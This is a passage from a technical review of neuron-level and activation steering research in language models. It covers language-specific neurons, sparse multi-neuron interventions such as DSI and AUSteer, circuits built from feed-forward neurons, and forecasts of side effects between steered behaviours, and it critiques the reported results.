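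Tang and colleagues also did the reverse, raising a language's neurons to their average values for that language. The model then answered 99% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian, up from 40%, and 97% of Vietnamese questions in Vietnamese, up from 60%. Content ratings improved in five of six languages. In this test the model only had to answer in the language of the question.

### Forcing a different language

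Gurgurov and colleagues set a harder task in 2025. They asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions in each of 21 languages and tried to make it answer in another. They set the source language's neurons to zero and increased each target-language neuron's value by its average for that language. With the top 5% of neurons, this produced the target language in 55.4% of cases. Replacing the target neurons' values with the averages succeeded in 42.8%. Adding only the difference between a neuron's average for the target language and its average for the other 20 succeeded in 51.2%. When they left the source language's neurons on, all three methods did 10 to 14 percentage points worse.

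Success depended heavily on the target language. Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were relatively easy to force, while languages that were probably rare in the training data were harder. A language classifier judged the answers, so the figures don't measure whether the answers made sense.

Zeroing a language's neurons alone suppresses that language but doesn't control which language replaces it. When Gurgurov and colleagues zeroed the English neurons and asked questions in English, a few answers came out in Spanish, French or Russian. When they also zeroed the French neurons, the answers shifted mainly to Russian, although some were still in English or French.

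*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) reports over 90% average success in steering three models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters. Its measure is much more lenient. It compares the log-probabilities of the same answer in the source and target languages, and counts any relative increase for the target language as a success. An edit with no systematic effect would score about 50%. Steering from Indonesian succeeded at least 92% of the time for nearly every target language. For Malay, which is very similar to Indonesian, the rate was only 48% in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 57% in Gemma 2 2B, but 86% in SeaLLMs 1.5B, which was trained mainly on Southeast Asian languages.

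In Llama 3.1 8B, Swedish and Danish share 290 LAPE neurons, about 75% of each set, while languages in non-Latin scripts share few with those in Latin script. Rahmanisa and colleagues found strong overlap between Indonesian and Malay, but also some among Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which aren't related. The models are weak in all three, so these shared neurons may respond to unfamiliar text in general.

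### Choosing a language is different from knowing it

Amplifying one language's neurons usually made the model worse at tasks in other languages. Across the six models that Rahmanisa and colleagues tested (up to 9 billion parameters), average accuracy fell by 3.4 to 7.2 points on XWinograd and by 1.4 to 6.0 points on XCOPA, both tests of commonsense reasoning. When the amplified neurons belonged to the language of the task, average accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.3 points on both tests.

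In their translation experiment, Qwen2.5 7B translated English into Portuguese. When the prompt said only "the target language", amplifying the Portuguese neurons raised the BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, from 1.3 to 25.3. When the prompt named Portuguese, the score was already 36.5, and amplification lowered it by 1.0. This suggests that the neurons can help select the output language but don't improve the model's ability to translate.

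Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested whether language neurons could improve a model's abilities. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on a task in English and tested them on it in other languages. The tasks were XNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and XQuAD, in which it finds the answer to a question in a passage. During testing, they set the test language's neurons to fixed values, such as each neuron's average on Wikipedia text in that language.

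They selected neurons with LAPE and with a rule of their own, which ranks neurons by how often their values exceed a 90th-percentile threshold. The second rule ranks neurons for each language separately, so it can select neurons that are active in every language. The two rules produced largely different sets of neurons.

No edit raised XNLI accuracy by more than 0.6 points. On XQuAD, a few edits helped more, but not consistently. Setting the neurons selected by the second rule to their averages raised the F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) for Chinese in Llama from 77.5 to 80.7. The same edit lowered the score for Vietnamese in Mistral Nemo from 74.6 to 43.3.

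Fine-tuning didn't help either. Mondal and colleagues trained the English neurons, the target language's neurons or both, along with the attention layers. XNLI accuracy in Llama stayed within half a point of the original model's, and training ten random neurons per layer gave almost the same results. But this is a weak test of the target language's neurons, because all the training text was in English, on which those neurons are seldom active.

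Mondal and colleagues suggest that the neurons are polysemantic and the tasks also depend on them, so overwriting them destroys useful information. That is plausible, but they didn't measure what else the neurons do. Two simpler explanations also fit. Setting a neuron to a fixed value, even its own average, removes its variation from token to token. In Llama, setting the Chinese LAPE neurons to their Chinese averages cut exact matches on XQuAD from 56% to 10%. For XNLI, a classification layer outputs one of three labels, so the model has no output language to choose.

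Gurgurov and colleagues dispute the negative result. They added to activations instead of replacing them and didn't fine-tune the model on any task. On the same two benchmarks and two others, most language pairs showed either no effect or gains of up to 10 to 20%. However, activating almost any language's neurons improved results in Hindi and Urdu, so at least part of the benefit doesn't come from matching the neurons to the language.

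### Zero as an "off" value

Mondal and colleagues also argue that zero isn't a true "off" value, because zeroing language neurons did little harm. The harm was small on XNLI, where accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points, but on XQuAD it depended on the rule used to select the neurons. The table gives F1 scores after setting each neuron to zero or to the 10th percentile of its activations on text in the language.

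| Model and language | Unedited | LAPE, zero | LAPE, 10th percentile | Second rule, zero | Second rule, 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Vietnamese | 73.5 | 69.2 | 43.2 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| Llama, Hindi | 64.1 | 49.9 | 62.8 | 62.9 | 58.6 |
| Llama, Chinese | 77.5 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 73.6 |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 74.6 | 45.0 | 41.2 | 74.5 | 6.5 |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 66.9 | 51.7 | 66.1 | 63.8 | 11.9 |
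| Mistral Nemo, Chinese | 74.9 | 53.3 | 68.9 | 76.2 | 17.0 |

Zeroing the LAPE neurons lowered the score by 16.5 points on average, while zeroing those from the second rule lowered it by only 0.3. For Hindi in both models, zeroing the LAPE neurons did far more harm than setting them to their 10th percentile, probably because these neurons are active on almost every Hindi token. Their 10th percentile would then be above zero, and zero would lie outside their normal range. For neurons from the second rule, zero may instead lie near the middle of the range, while the 10th percentile is a large negative value.

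Most neurons in a model usually have activations below zero. For Llama, Mondal and colleagues report an average activation of about −0.26, and even the 75th percentile is slightly negative. But LAPE selects unusual neurons. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applied LAPE to programming languages, reports a threshold of 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B. With that threshold, a neuron assigned to a language has a gate output above zero on more than half of that language's tokens, so its median gate output on those tokens is positive.

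A neuron set to zero adds nothing to the residual stream, but zero may not be its value when the language is absent. The Swish function returns about −0.23 for a gate reading of −0.7, so a neuron with a negative gate reading still makes a small contribution. Setting such a neuron to zero raises its gate output.

This could explain an odd result from Rahmanisa and colleagues. When the models completed Indonesian sentences, zeroing the English neurons should have made English answers less likely, but it shifted the balance toward English in 84% of cases in Qwen2.5 0.5B and 100% in Gemma 2 2B. Setting the neurons to their 10th percentile within the sentence shifted it toward English in only 34% and 10% of cases. Zeroing the Russian neurons worked as intended, with the balance shifting toward Russian in only 3% and 19% of cases. Whether zeroing suppresses a language therefore depends on the values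 its neurons take in the given text. A better "off" value might be each neuron's average on text in other languages.

### Script more than grammar

When Tang and colleagues zeroed the neurons they had identified using Simplified Chinese text, the model answered a question in Traditional characters mixed with English. This suggests some "Chinese" neurons are specific to one Chinese script.

Verma and colleagues tested this in 2026 by converting text into Latin letters and running LAPE again. In Llama 3.2 1B, the neurons for the original and romanised versions of a language typically had a Jaccard overlap below 0.3, even though the sentences were the same. The romanised versions shared almost no neurons with English either. Even removing accents and other marks from romanised Hindi produced a largely different set of neurons. The separation also appeared in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which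 could translate romanised text reasonably well, so poor comprehension of romanised text doesn't fully explain it.

Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the sets much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between the sets from original and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7. This is weaker evidence that the neurons ignore grammar than it appears, because LAPE averages over all tokens and shuffled text contains the same words. Any neuron that responds mainly to individual words will be selected with either version of the text.

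Some neurons did respond to a language in both scripts, and these were the best predictors of the language's family, grammar and sound system. But they had little influence on which language the model wrote. When Verma and colleagues replaced these neurons' values during Hindi text with their average values for English, perplexity changed by only 5%. Doing the same to neurons specific to the Hindi script made the 1B model switch to fluent English.

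The same edit to the script-specific neurons lowered perplexity by 69% in the 1B model but raised it almost eightfold in Llama 3 8B. The neurons clearly matter in both models, but the edit may not switch the language cleanly in the larger one.

### Leakage between Hindi and Spanish

Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to make Hindi or Spanish the default language of Llama 3 8B with a method called Neural FOXP2. Its "language neurons" are features that an autoencoder learns from the residual stream. The method selects features that respond to the target language and raise the probability of that language's tokens. It then shifts them along the main directions in which they differ between English and the target language.

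Saha and colleagues tested whether pushing the model toward Hindi also pushes it toward Spanish. They report that this leakage was 0.03 for the full method, 0.09 when they edited the selected features without restricting the directions, and 0.18 when they used the main directions on all features. Editing random features gave a leakage of 0.08, although it barely made Hindi more likely.

These figures don't match the paper's definition of leakage. The paper scores a language by the probability of its tokens minus the probability of English tokens. The Hindi score rose from −0.55 to 0.30. Since the Hindi and English probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the English probability must have ended at 0.35 or less. The Spanish score must then have ended at −0.35 or higher, up at least 0.17 from its starting value of −0.52, even if the model never produced a Spanish word. The reported leakage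 of 0.03 must therefore measure something else. The paper also says that the method "is expected to improve" its scores, so it is unclear how many of the table's figures are completed measurements.

Even if the figure is right, it comes from what should be an easy case, since Hindi and Spanish have different scripts and share few words. Steering toward Spanish and measuring leakage into Portuguese would be closer to the problem of separating formality from politeness.

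### Removing language neurons in 17 models

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (August 2026), Wu, Zhao and Chen reported a broader test on 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much a neuron affects the model's predictions. They then zeroed the top-ranked neurons for Chinese or English and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language.

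Removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the English neurons hurt Chinese much more than English.

One possible reason is that these models also rely on English-like representations when they process other languages, so "English" neurons help process those languages too. That would fit another finding by Rahmanisa and colleagues, that amplifying English neurons consistently lowered XWinograd accuracy. But the asymmetry depends on how the neurons are ranked. When Wu and colleagues instead selected neurons by how much more active they were in one language, both the Chinese and the English effects were significant in seven of the nine models they retested. The test set also had only 12 sentences per language.

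The two rankings differ because a neuron can be active without having an effect, but selectivity still helps find useful neurons. In Rahmanisa and colleagues' experiments, LAPE neurons steered output language better than neurons chosen only for always being active in the language.

### Why styles might overlap more than languages

The most obvious difference is that languages use different words almost everywhere, while styles share most of theirs. LAPE magnifies this difference. Suppose a fifth of the words in formal text are distinctively formal, and a neuron is active on exactly those words. Its activation probability is 0.2, so LAPE drops it, even though it separates the styles perfectly. A neuron that responds to Chinese characters is active on nearly every token of Chinese text, so it passes easily. To pass, a style neuron must be active on about half of all tokens or more, and most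 of those tokens are ordinary words that occur in both styles. The experiments with romanised and shuffled text support this explanation for languages, but they didn't include styles. Running LAPE only on the words that differ between formal and informal versions of the same sentence could test it for styles.

Similarity between the texts being compared probably also affects how much their neurons overlap. Lai and colleagues compared Democratic and Republican text in English, which is closer to comparing Swedish with Danish than French with Chinese. Related languages do have high overlap, but they usually share both words and script, so this doesn't show which matters. Hindi and Urdu would make a good test because they are very similar when spoken but have different scripts.

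The results also aren't directly comparable because Tang and colleagues ran LAPE on seven languages, while Lai and colleagues ran it on two parties. With only two attributes, the rule can't favour neurons active for a few attributes and inactive for the rest. Running it on pairs of languages would show how much the number of attributes matters, but none of these studies reports such a test.

Finally, languages may share more neurons than LAPE suggests. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, selected neurons in Llama 3 8B by how far their output moves the residual stream toward its average state for a language. Among the top 1,000 neurons in the later layers, Dutch and Italian had a Jaccard overlap of 0.51, and Japanese and Dutch 0.23. Japanese and Dutch are unrelated and use different scripts, yet they share about 370 of their 1,000 neurons. Chance would produce about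 70 even if all of the neurons were in a single layer. Some of the shared neurons may move the model away from English, whatever the target language. If so, choosing between Japanese and Dutch would require combining them with other neurons, just as changing formality without changing politeness might require combining shared style neurons.

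## Small sets of interacting neurons

Nearly all the methods described so far score neurons one at a time and then edit the highest-scoring ones together. This works well only if a neuron's effect doesn't depend much on what the edit does to the others. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*. Their method, DSI, searches for a whole set of neurons and gives each its own strength. Editing 64 neurons this way was usually enough to make three open models perform a task that the prompt never described. Small edits can therefore be powerful, but the experiments mostly measure how well an edit produces its target, so it is much less clear whether these edits leave other behavior unchanged.

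Searching for a set of neurons is an older idea. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), De Cao, Schmid and colleagues trained a mask to pick out a small group of neurons responsible for a single phenomenon.

### Choosing neurons and strengths together

In the main experiments, a neuron is one coordinate of an attention head's output at the last token, before the head writes to the residual stream. Each head outputs 128 or 256 numbers, for a total of 86,016 neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, 147,456 in Qwen 3 8B and 69,632 in Gemma 3 4B.

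To make a model answer a country's name with its capital, for example, DSI works as follows:

1. Give the model 100 prompts that each contain ten worked examples of the task, and 100 prompts with no examples. For each neuron, compute dᵢ, its average activation with examples minus its average without them.
2. On the prompts without examples, use a gradient to estimate how much raising the neuron by one unit would raise the correct answer's logit (its score before the model turns scores into probabilities). Multiply this estimate by dᵢ to get the neuron's expected effect.
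3. Start with the n neurons that have the largest expected effects, and give each a strength sᵢ of 1.
4. Adjust the strengths step by step to raise the correct answer's logit, recalculating the gradient each time with the current edit in place. Neurons can enter or leave the set, but at most n can have a non-zero strength. Stop after at most 50 steps, and repeat the search from ten slightly different starting points.
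5. To steer the model, add sᵢ × dᵢ to each selected neuron.

Ordinary gradients are unreliable in deep networks, so step 2 uses a modified gradient that treats some of the network's nonlinear operations as constants.

Step 4 is needed because transformers multiply activations, for instance in attention. Suppose a later layer multiplies the values of two neurons, both currently 1. Raising either neuron alone to 3 adds 2 to the product, so adding the separate estimates gives a gain of 4 for raising both. The real gain is 8, because the product goes from 1 to 9. If the method raises one neuron to 3 and then recalculates, it correctly predicts that raising the other will add 6.

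### What happens when two neurons change at once

Ernst and colleagues looked for such effects in Llama 3.2 3B as it translated English words into French. They sampled single neurons and pairs from the 16 with the largest expected effects, varied their strengths and averaged the correct answer's logit over 100 test prompts. Some of these neurons lowered the logit, contrary to the gradient-based prediction that they would raise it. The effects also weren't proportional to strength. For pairs, the logit was highest when the two neurons had different strengths.

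Unequal strengths alone don't prove the interaction that Ernst and colleagues describe. If one neuron always works best at strength 2 and another at strength 5, the best combination is unequal even though neither affects the other. The neurons interact if the first one's best strength changes, say from 2 to 1, when the second is set to 5. Ernst and colleagues plot the logit for several pairs but don't quantify the interactions, and they test only one task in one model.

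Ranking neurons separately can still be unreliable, especially when based on activity alone, because even a direct estimate of the effect had the wrong sign for some of the top 16 neurons. It can also miss neurons that are useful only in combination, such as one that cancels another's unwanted effect on politeness.

### Twelve tasks

The main test uses 12 simple tasks. In six, the answer is in the prompt, as when the model must pick the fruit from a list of one fruit and two animals. In the other six, the model must produce an answer that isn't in the prompt, such as a capital city, a French translation or the past tense of a verb. The test prompts contain only an input, such as "Ecuador", with no instruction or examples. The unedited models usually fail because the prompts don't specify the task, so the test measures whether an edit can select a task rather than improve an ability.

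The table shows average accuracy in percent, first on tasks that require a new answer, then on tasks whose answer appears in the prompt. A function vector is a steering vector built from the average outputs of influential attention heads. The last two rows use as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates, which is between 2,560 and 4,096.

| Edit | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
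|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 28 | 4 / 3 | 1 / 12 |
| Function vector, best layer for each task | 57 / 63 | 33 / 43 | not tested |
| 64 neurons, one shared strength | 66 / 73 | 53 / 65 | 72 / 74 |
| 64 neurons, DSI | 89 / 98 | 87 / 98 | 86 / 96 |
| Thousands of neurons, one shared strength | 84 / 85 | 80 / 83 | 88 / 85 |
| Thousands of neurons, DSI | 90 / 99 | 89 / 99 | 89 / 99 |

With 64 neurons, less than 0.1% of those available, DSI did nearly as well as with thousands. It often matched or beat prompting with ten worked examples. Ernst and colleagues say that 4 to 32 neurons are enough for many tasks, but this varies a lot by task. In the first version of the paper, eight neurons averaged only 51% to 63% on the tasks that require a new answer, and as little as 12% on one of them.

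The comparison with function vectors isn't a fair test of neurons against directions. DSI adjusts its edit to raise the logits of correct answers on training prompts, while a function vector is an average with no such training. A steering vector trained toward the same goal might do much better. The rows with one shared strength are a closer comparison, and there DSI gained 14 to 34 percentage points with 64 neurons. But the search changes both which neurons are in the set and how strong each edit is, so the gain doesn't show how much interactions matter. Choosing each neuron's best strength separately, then applying them together, would help isolate the effect of interactions.

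When Ernst and colleagues restricted the search to a single layer, a third of the way through the model, sets of 64 or more neurons still worked well. Distributing the edit across layers gave a substantial advantage only for smaller sets.

### Is editing fewer neurons better?

Ernst and colleagues cite another recent method that edits very few coordinates. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, argue that steering a whole layer mixes helpful coordinates with harmful ones. Their method, AUSteer, edits at most 100 coordinates of the attention or feed-forward outputs. (In the feed-forward case, these are not the units in the middle of the layer.)

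AUSteer compares each coordinate's values across up to 1,000 pairs of texts, such as a question with a correct answer and the same question with a wrong one. The coordinate's score r is the share of pairs in which its value is higher for the correct answer, or the share in which it is lower, whichever is larger. AUSteer then multiplies the coordinate by 1 + αr if it is more often higher for the correct answer, or by 1 − αr if it is more often lower, where α sets the overall strength.

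The feed-forward version raised average accuracy on five tests of common sense and arithmetic from 56.0% to 61.3% in Llama 2 7B and from 78.2% to 84.0% in Gemma 2 9B. The best competing method, which edits whole attention heads, reached 59.5% and 82.1%. Editing more coordinates made the method worse. On COPA in Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 70.8% with no edit, 82.8% with fewer than 100 coordinates edited, 77.2% with 200 and 73.2% with 500. The gain disappeared with 1,000 or more.

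Feng and colleagues conclude that steering should be limited to a few relevant coordinates. That may be true of their method, but DSI performs no worse when it edits thousands of neurons. Even the simpler version with one shared strength improved from 66% to 84% in Llama on tasks that require a new answer. The number of neurons therefore can't be the whole explanation.

AUSteer's formula for edit strength is a more likely cause. A coordinate that doesn't distinguish correct from wrong answers has a score of about 0.5, so it still gets half the strength of a perfect one. AurA, by contrast, gives a useless detector a multiplier of 1, which leaves it unchanged. The best values of α in AUSteer ranged from 8 to 100, which makes the edits very strong. With α = 10, a coordinate that is higher for the correct answer in 90% of pairs grows tenfold. One that is lower in 90% of pairs gets a multiplier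 of −8, so its sign flips, although Feng and colleagues say that the edit preserves the sign. Editing thousands of coordinates this strongly, many of them uninformative, could easily cancel any benefit.

They also found that different tasks shared very few of the selected coordinates in Gemma 2 9B, and took this as a sign that the coordinates are highly specialised. But such short lists would rarely overlap by chance, so low overlap would be expected whether or not the coordinates are specialised. Two random lists of 100 from a pool of about 130,000 coordinates, the number available in Llama 2 7B, would share only 0.08 on average.

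### Steering whole replies

Choosing a single word is much easier than changing a whole reply, so Ernst and colleagues also tested DSI on AxBench, which measures how well a method can make a model include a given concept while it follows an unrelated instruction. The concepts are short descriptions of features that sparse autoencoders found in Gemma 2, such as "phrases expressing uncertainty or opinion". They tested 500 concepts in each of the 2B and 9B models.

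Each concept comes with 72 texts that GPT-4o-mini wrote to include it and 72 ordinary replies without it. DSI searches for neurons that make the texts with the concept more probable, then edits those neurons at every token except the opening marker. GPT-4o-mini gives each steered reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which gives low ratings extra weight. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any rating of 0 gives 0.

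When DSI could edit as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates (2,304 or 3,584), it scored about as well as recent steering methods that change every coordinate. It kept that performance with 1,024 neurons but did worse with 64, roughly matching the older baselines. This suggests that changing a property of a whole reply takes a much larger set of neurons than selecting a task. Steering a style such as formality is probably more like steering these concepts than selecting a task such as naming capitals.

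The ratings for instruction following and fluency cover some side effects, but the published results don't show how steering one concept changes the others. For example, an edit for expressing uncertainty might also make replies more polite. The search doesn't penalise this, because the quantity that DSI maximises depends only on the target concept. One could subtract a penalty for any shift in politeness from that quantity, and the search could then use one neuron to cancel another's side effect.

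### When related concepts share neurons

For the 9B model, Ernst and colleagues compared the 256-neuron sets for 150 concepts they could steer successfully. They measured the overlap between each pair of sets by Jaccard similarity and grouped the concepts with the most similar sets. This produced 26 groups and left 15 concepts ungrouped.

Many of the groups contain attributes that are intuitively related. One contains expressions of surprise, playful sounds, informal pronouns and abbreviations, and conversational phrases. Another contains references to studies, academic journals and research data. This overlap is more informative than most because DSI selects neurons for their effect on the output rather than their activity. It suggests that some shared neurons reflect a real relationship between attributes, and that leaving them out of an edit would exclude some of the neurons that help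 produce the target attribute.

Some groups are less coherent. One of the largest sets in the list combines past-tense verbs, real estate, cities, particle physics and winning competitions. Ernst and colleagues judge most groups semantically coherent, but they don't compare them with human ratings of similarity. Fedzechkina and colleagues did make that comparison for everyday concepts. Some overlapping sets may also simply promote the same words.

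Ernst and colleagues found 81 neurons that each appeared in more than 80% of the 150 sets, so these neurons make up at least a quarter of an average set. They suggest that these neurons help express concepts in general. But the neurons may merely make Gemma write more like GPT-4o-mini. That would help with every concept, because GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contain the concept, while the comparison texts are ordinary model outputs. Ernst and colleagues' explanation would be more convincing if the 81 neurons still appeared in most of the sets when the same model wrote both kinds of text.

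### Circuits in feed-forward neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also presents evidence for small sets of neurons, but uses a different method. DSI adds something to a working model, whereas this study measures how much of the model can be frozen before a behaviour breaks. The neurons it studies are the usual hidden units of the feed-forward layers in Llama 3.1 8B.

The main task is to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between the two verbs, using a modified gradient similar to the one in DSI. They kept the top-ranked neurons and set all the others to their averages over the dataset. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. When they instead set only these neurons to their averages,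 the preference almost disappeared.

The neurons outside the set of 200 were held at their averages, which still carry everything the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The small set only has to supply what differs between sentences, mainly whether the subject is singular or plural.

A second experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Rescaling the neurons in five of the groups changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital.

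One neuron out of more than 450,000, number 8,079 in layer 23, had a strong effect by itself. It belongs to the "say a capital" group. By multiplying its activation by a number between 0 and 2, the researchers could make the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions. But all the questions follow the same pattern, and the test measured only the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city. The neuron may do other things in other kinds of text.

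In the verb task, sets of feed-forward neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good sets of coordinates from the same layers' outputs. The researchers attribute this to the activation function, which encourages features to align with individual feed-forward neurons. This makes DSI's success harder to interpret, because no activation function acts separately on the coordinates of a head's output. Rotating those coordinates and adjusting the weights to match would not change what the model computes. If DSI still needed only 64 coordinates after a random rotation, its results would reflect the power of the search more than the neurons themselves.

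### Neurons against learned features

Many researchers doubt that neurons are the right units of analysis. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that circuits built from neurons and attention heads are unsuitable for many practical uses because these components are polysemantic and hard to interpret. They build circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead. If a feature represented a single concept, researchers could change that concept without affecting others.

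The main practical example in *Sparse Feature Circuits* is a method called SHIFT. A person looks at the features that a classifier relies on and judges which are irrelevant to the task, and SHIFT removes those. The paper reports that this makes the classifier generalise better. SHIFT requires units that a person can understand well enough to judge, which is a higher standard than forming a small circuit.

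*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* answers part of this case by finding that, with the better gradient estimate, feed-forward neurons give circuits as small and accurate as those made from learned features. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the layers' outputs. Learned features also have drawbacks. They reproduce the model's activations only approximately, and the remaining error can contain information that no feature explains. Autoencoders can also split one concept across several features, or let a specific feature take over part of a general one.

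But neurons may not separate concepts as well as learned features do, even though their circuits are equally small. Many neurons in a 200-neuron circuit might also do unrelated work, which the verb test would not detect. Learned features may not separate concepts cleanly either. When Haider and colleagues zeroed features for one category of text in Gemma 2 2B, the other categories lost almost as much as the target. To find out which separates concepts better for steering, researchers would have to edit neurons and learned features until both changed the target equally, then compare what else had changed.

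### Training a model to have more selective neurons

Researchers can train a model to develop selective neurons instead of searching for them in a finished model. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) did this in *TopK Language Models* by limiting how many coordinates of the hidden state, here called neurons, can be active at once. At each token, every layer except the last two keeps its 64 largest values out of 1,024 or 2,048 and sets the rest to zero, so only 3% to 6% of the neurons are active. The restriction is introduced gradually over the first fifth of training.

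To measure selectivity, Takahashi and colleagues computed the entropy of each neuron's average activation over the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The entropy was about 6 to 7 in the restricted layers, compared with roughly 8 to 9.5 in most layers of an ordinary model. If these figures use natural logarithms, a neuron that responded equally to about 665 tokens would have an entropy of 6.5, and one that responded equally to about 8,100 would have an entropy of 9. Neurons therefore became more selective, but most still responded to hundreds of tokens. Some of the drop in entropy is automatic, since a neuron that is usually zero can't spread its activity very evenly.

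Takahashi and colleagues then steered the model by adding between 5 and 30 to a single neuron at every token. After the opening "Once upon a time", raising a "science" neuron produced a story about scientists, and raising a "history" neuron produced a passage about Greeks and Romans. The other two examples were much less fluent. Raising a "work" neuron produced a repetitive description of an engine, and raising a "number" neuron produced a nearly meaningless string of number words. They chose and labelled these neurons by hand, didn't score the outputs, and didn't steer single neurons in the ordinary model, so it is unclear whether the training improved control.

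The restriction also made the models worse. In the largest version, with 24 layers and 2,048 coordinates, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, fell from 64.1% to 32.6%, where guessing gives about 25%. On HellaSwag it fell from 37.5% to 27.9%. Losses this large make the restricted model a poor substitute for an ordinary one, even if its neurons are highly selective. Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences between the two models as just a few points, which is true of some other tests but not of ARC-Easy or HellaSwag.

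## Side effects between attributes and whether similarity predicts them

Most of the experiments described so far measured the attribute they steered and sometimes fluency or a general skill, such as the arithmetic that personality edits can damage. Few measured other attributes, so whether an edit for formality also changes politeness is usually a guess based on how many neurons the two share. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered dozens of behaviours one at a time and scored all the others. They used steering vectors instead of neuron sets, but their results matter for any attempt to predict side effects from similarity.

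### Measuring one side effect

The experiments cover 67 behaviours, such as empathy, humour, initiative and strictness about refusing, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues took about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it. They computed the steering vector as the average difference in the residual stream between the two prompts in each pair. They used only the vectors that reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, which left 52, 52 and 47 vectors in the three models.

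To find out how steering toward empathy affects humour, for example, the method works as follows:

1. Find the widest range of steering strengths, from negative to positive, at which the model still writes normal text.
2. Choose five evenly spaced strengths in that range. At each one, generate four replies to each of 96 prompts, which range from coding questions to angry complaints and borderline-harmful requests.
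3. Have another model, Gemma-4-31B, rate the humour of every reply from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, fit a straight line to the ratings as a function of strength, then average the 96 slopes.
5. Multiply the average slope by the width of the range.

If the strengths run from −2 to 2 and the average humour rating rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4, the slope is 0.1 and the result is 0.4. That result is one entry in what Ong and colleagues call the cross-effect matrix, which has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Filling the matrix took about 128,000 replies per model.

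### Many side effects, few patterns

After correcting for the number of tests, Ong and colleagues found a significant side effect in 33% of tested pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering one behaviour therefore changed 22 to 33 others on average. Most changes were modest, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale. The largest change in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering toward clear explanations of policy made the model show more initiative.

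A single pattern explains about 64% of the variance in each matrix. It runs from initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching at one end to short, punchy replies at the other. Many side effects that look separate may therefore all come from the edit making the model elaborate more or less. But other patterns contribute more than this one to between 43% and 50% of the significant effects.

The judge might give longer replies higher scores on many behaviours, so Ong and colleagues adjusted the ratings for length. The dominant pattern remained, and reply length explained at most 19% of the variance in the matrix. Random steering vectors changed scores by only about 0.007 points even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though this control covered just six cases.

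The weakest part of the evidence is its link to human judgement. A second judge model's ratings closely matched the first's, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the replies both rated. The only human check on the main behaviours was by one author, who corrected ratings that a language model had drafted. These corrected ratings met the study's standard of agreement for only 4 of 15 behaviours.

### Why similar vectors need not have similar effects

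Researchers often use cosine similarity to check whether two steering vectors will interfere. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In this study, it explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in side effects for behaviours not used to fit the prediction. The best of several refined versions reached 22%, 23% and 19%, but these figures are somewhat optimistic because Ong and colleagues chose the best version for each model after seeing the results. A vector's similarity to the refusal vector, a common safety check, had no positive correlation with its effect on refusal.

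Side effects between two attributes can depend on which one is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Ong and colleagues retested these opposite-sign pairs more strictly and confirmed all 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 they could test in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen.

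Steering toward one attribute can change another even when the cosine similarity of their vectors is zero. Suppose thoroughness depends only on length, and uncertainty disclosure only on the number of caveats. The thoroughness vector raises length by 2 and caveats by 1, while the uncertainty vector lowers length by 1 and raises caveats by 2. Steering toward thoroughness then raises uncertainty disclosure by 1, while steering toward uncertainty disclosure lowers thoroughness by 1. Cosine similarity would predict neither side effect, because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0.

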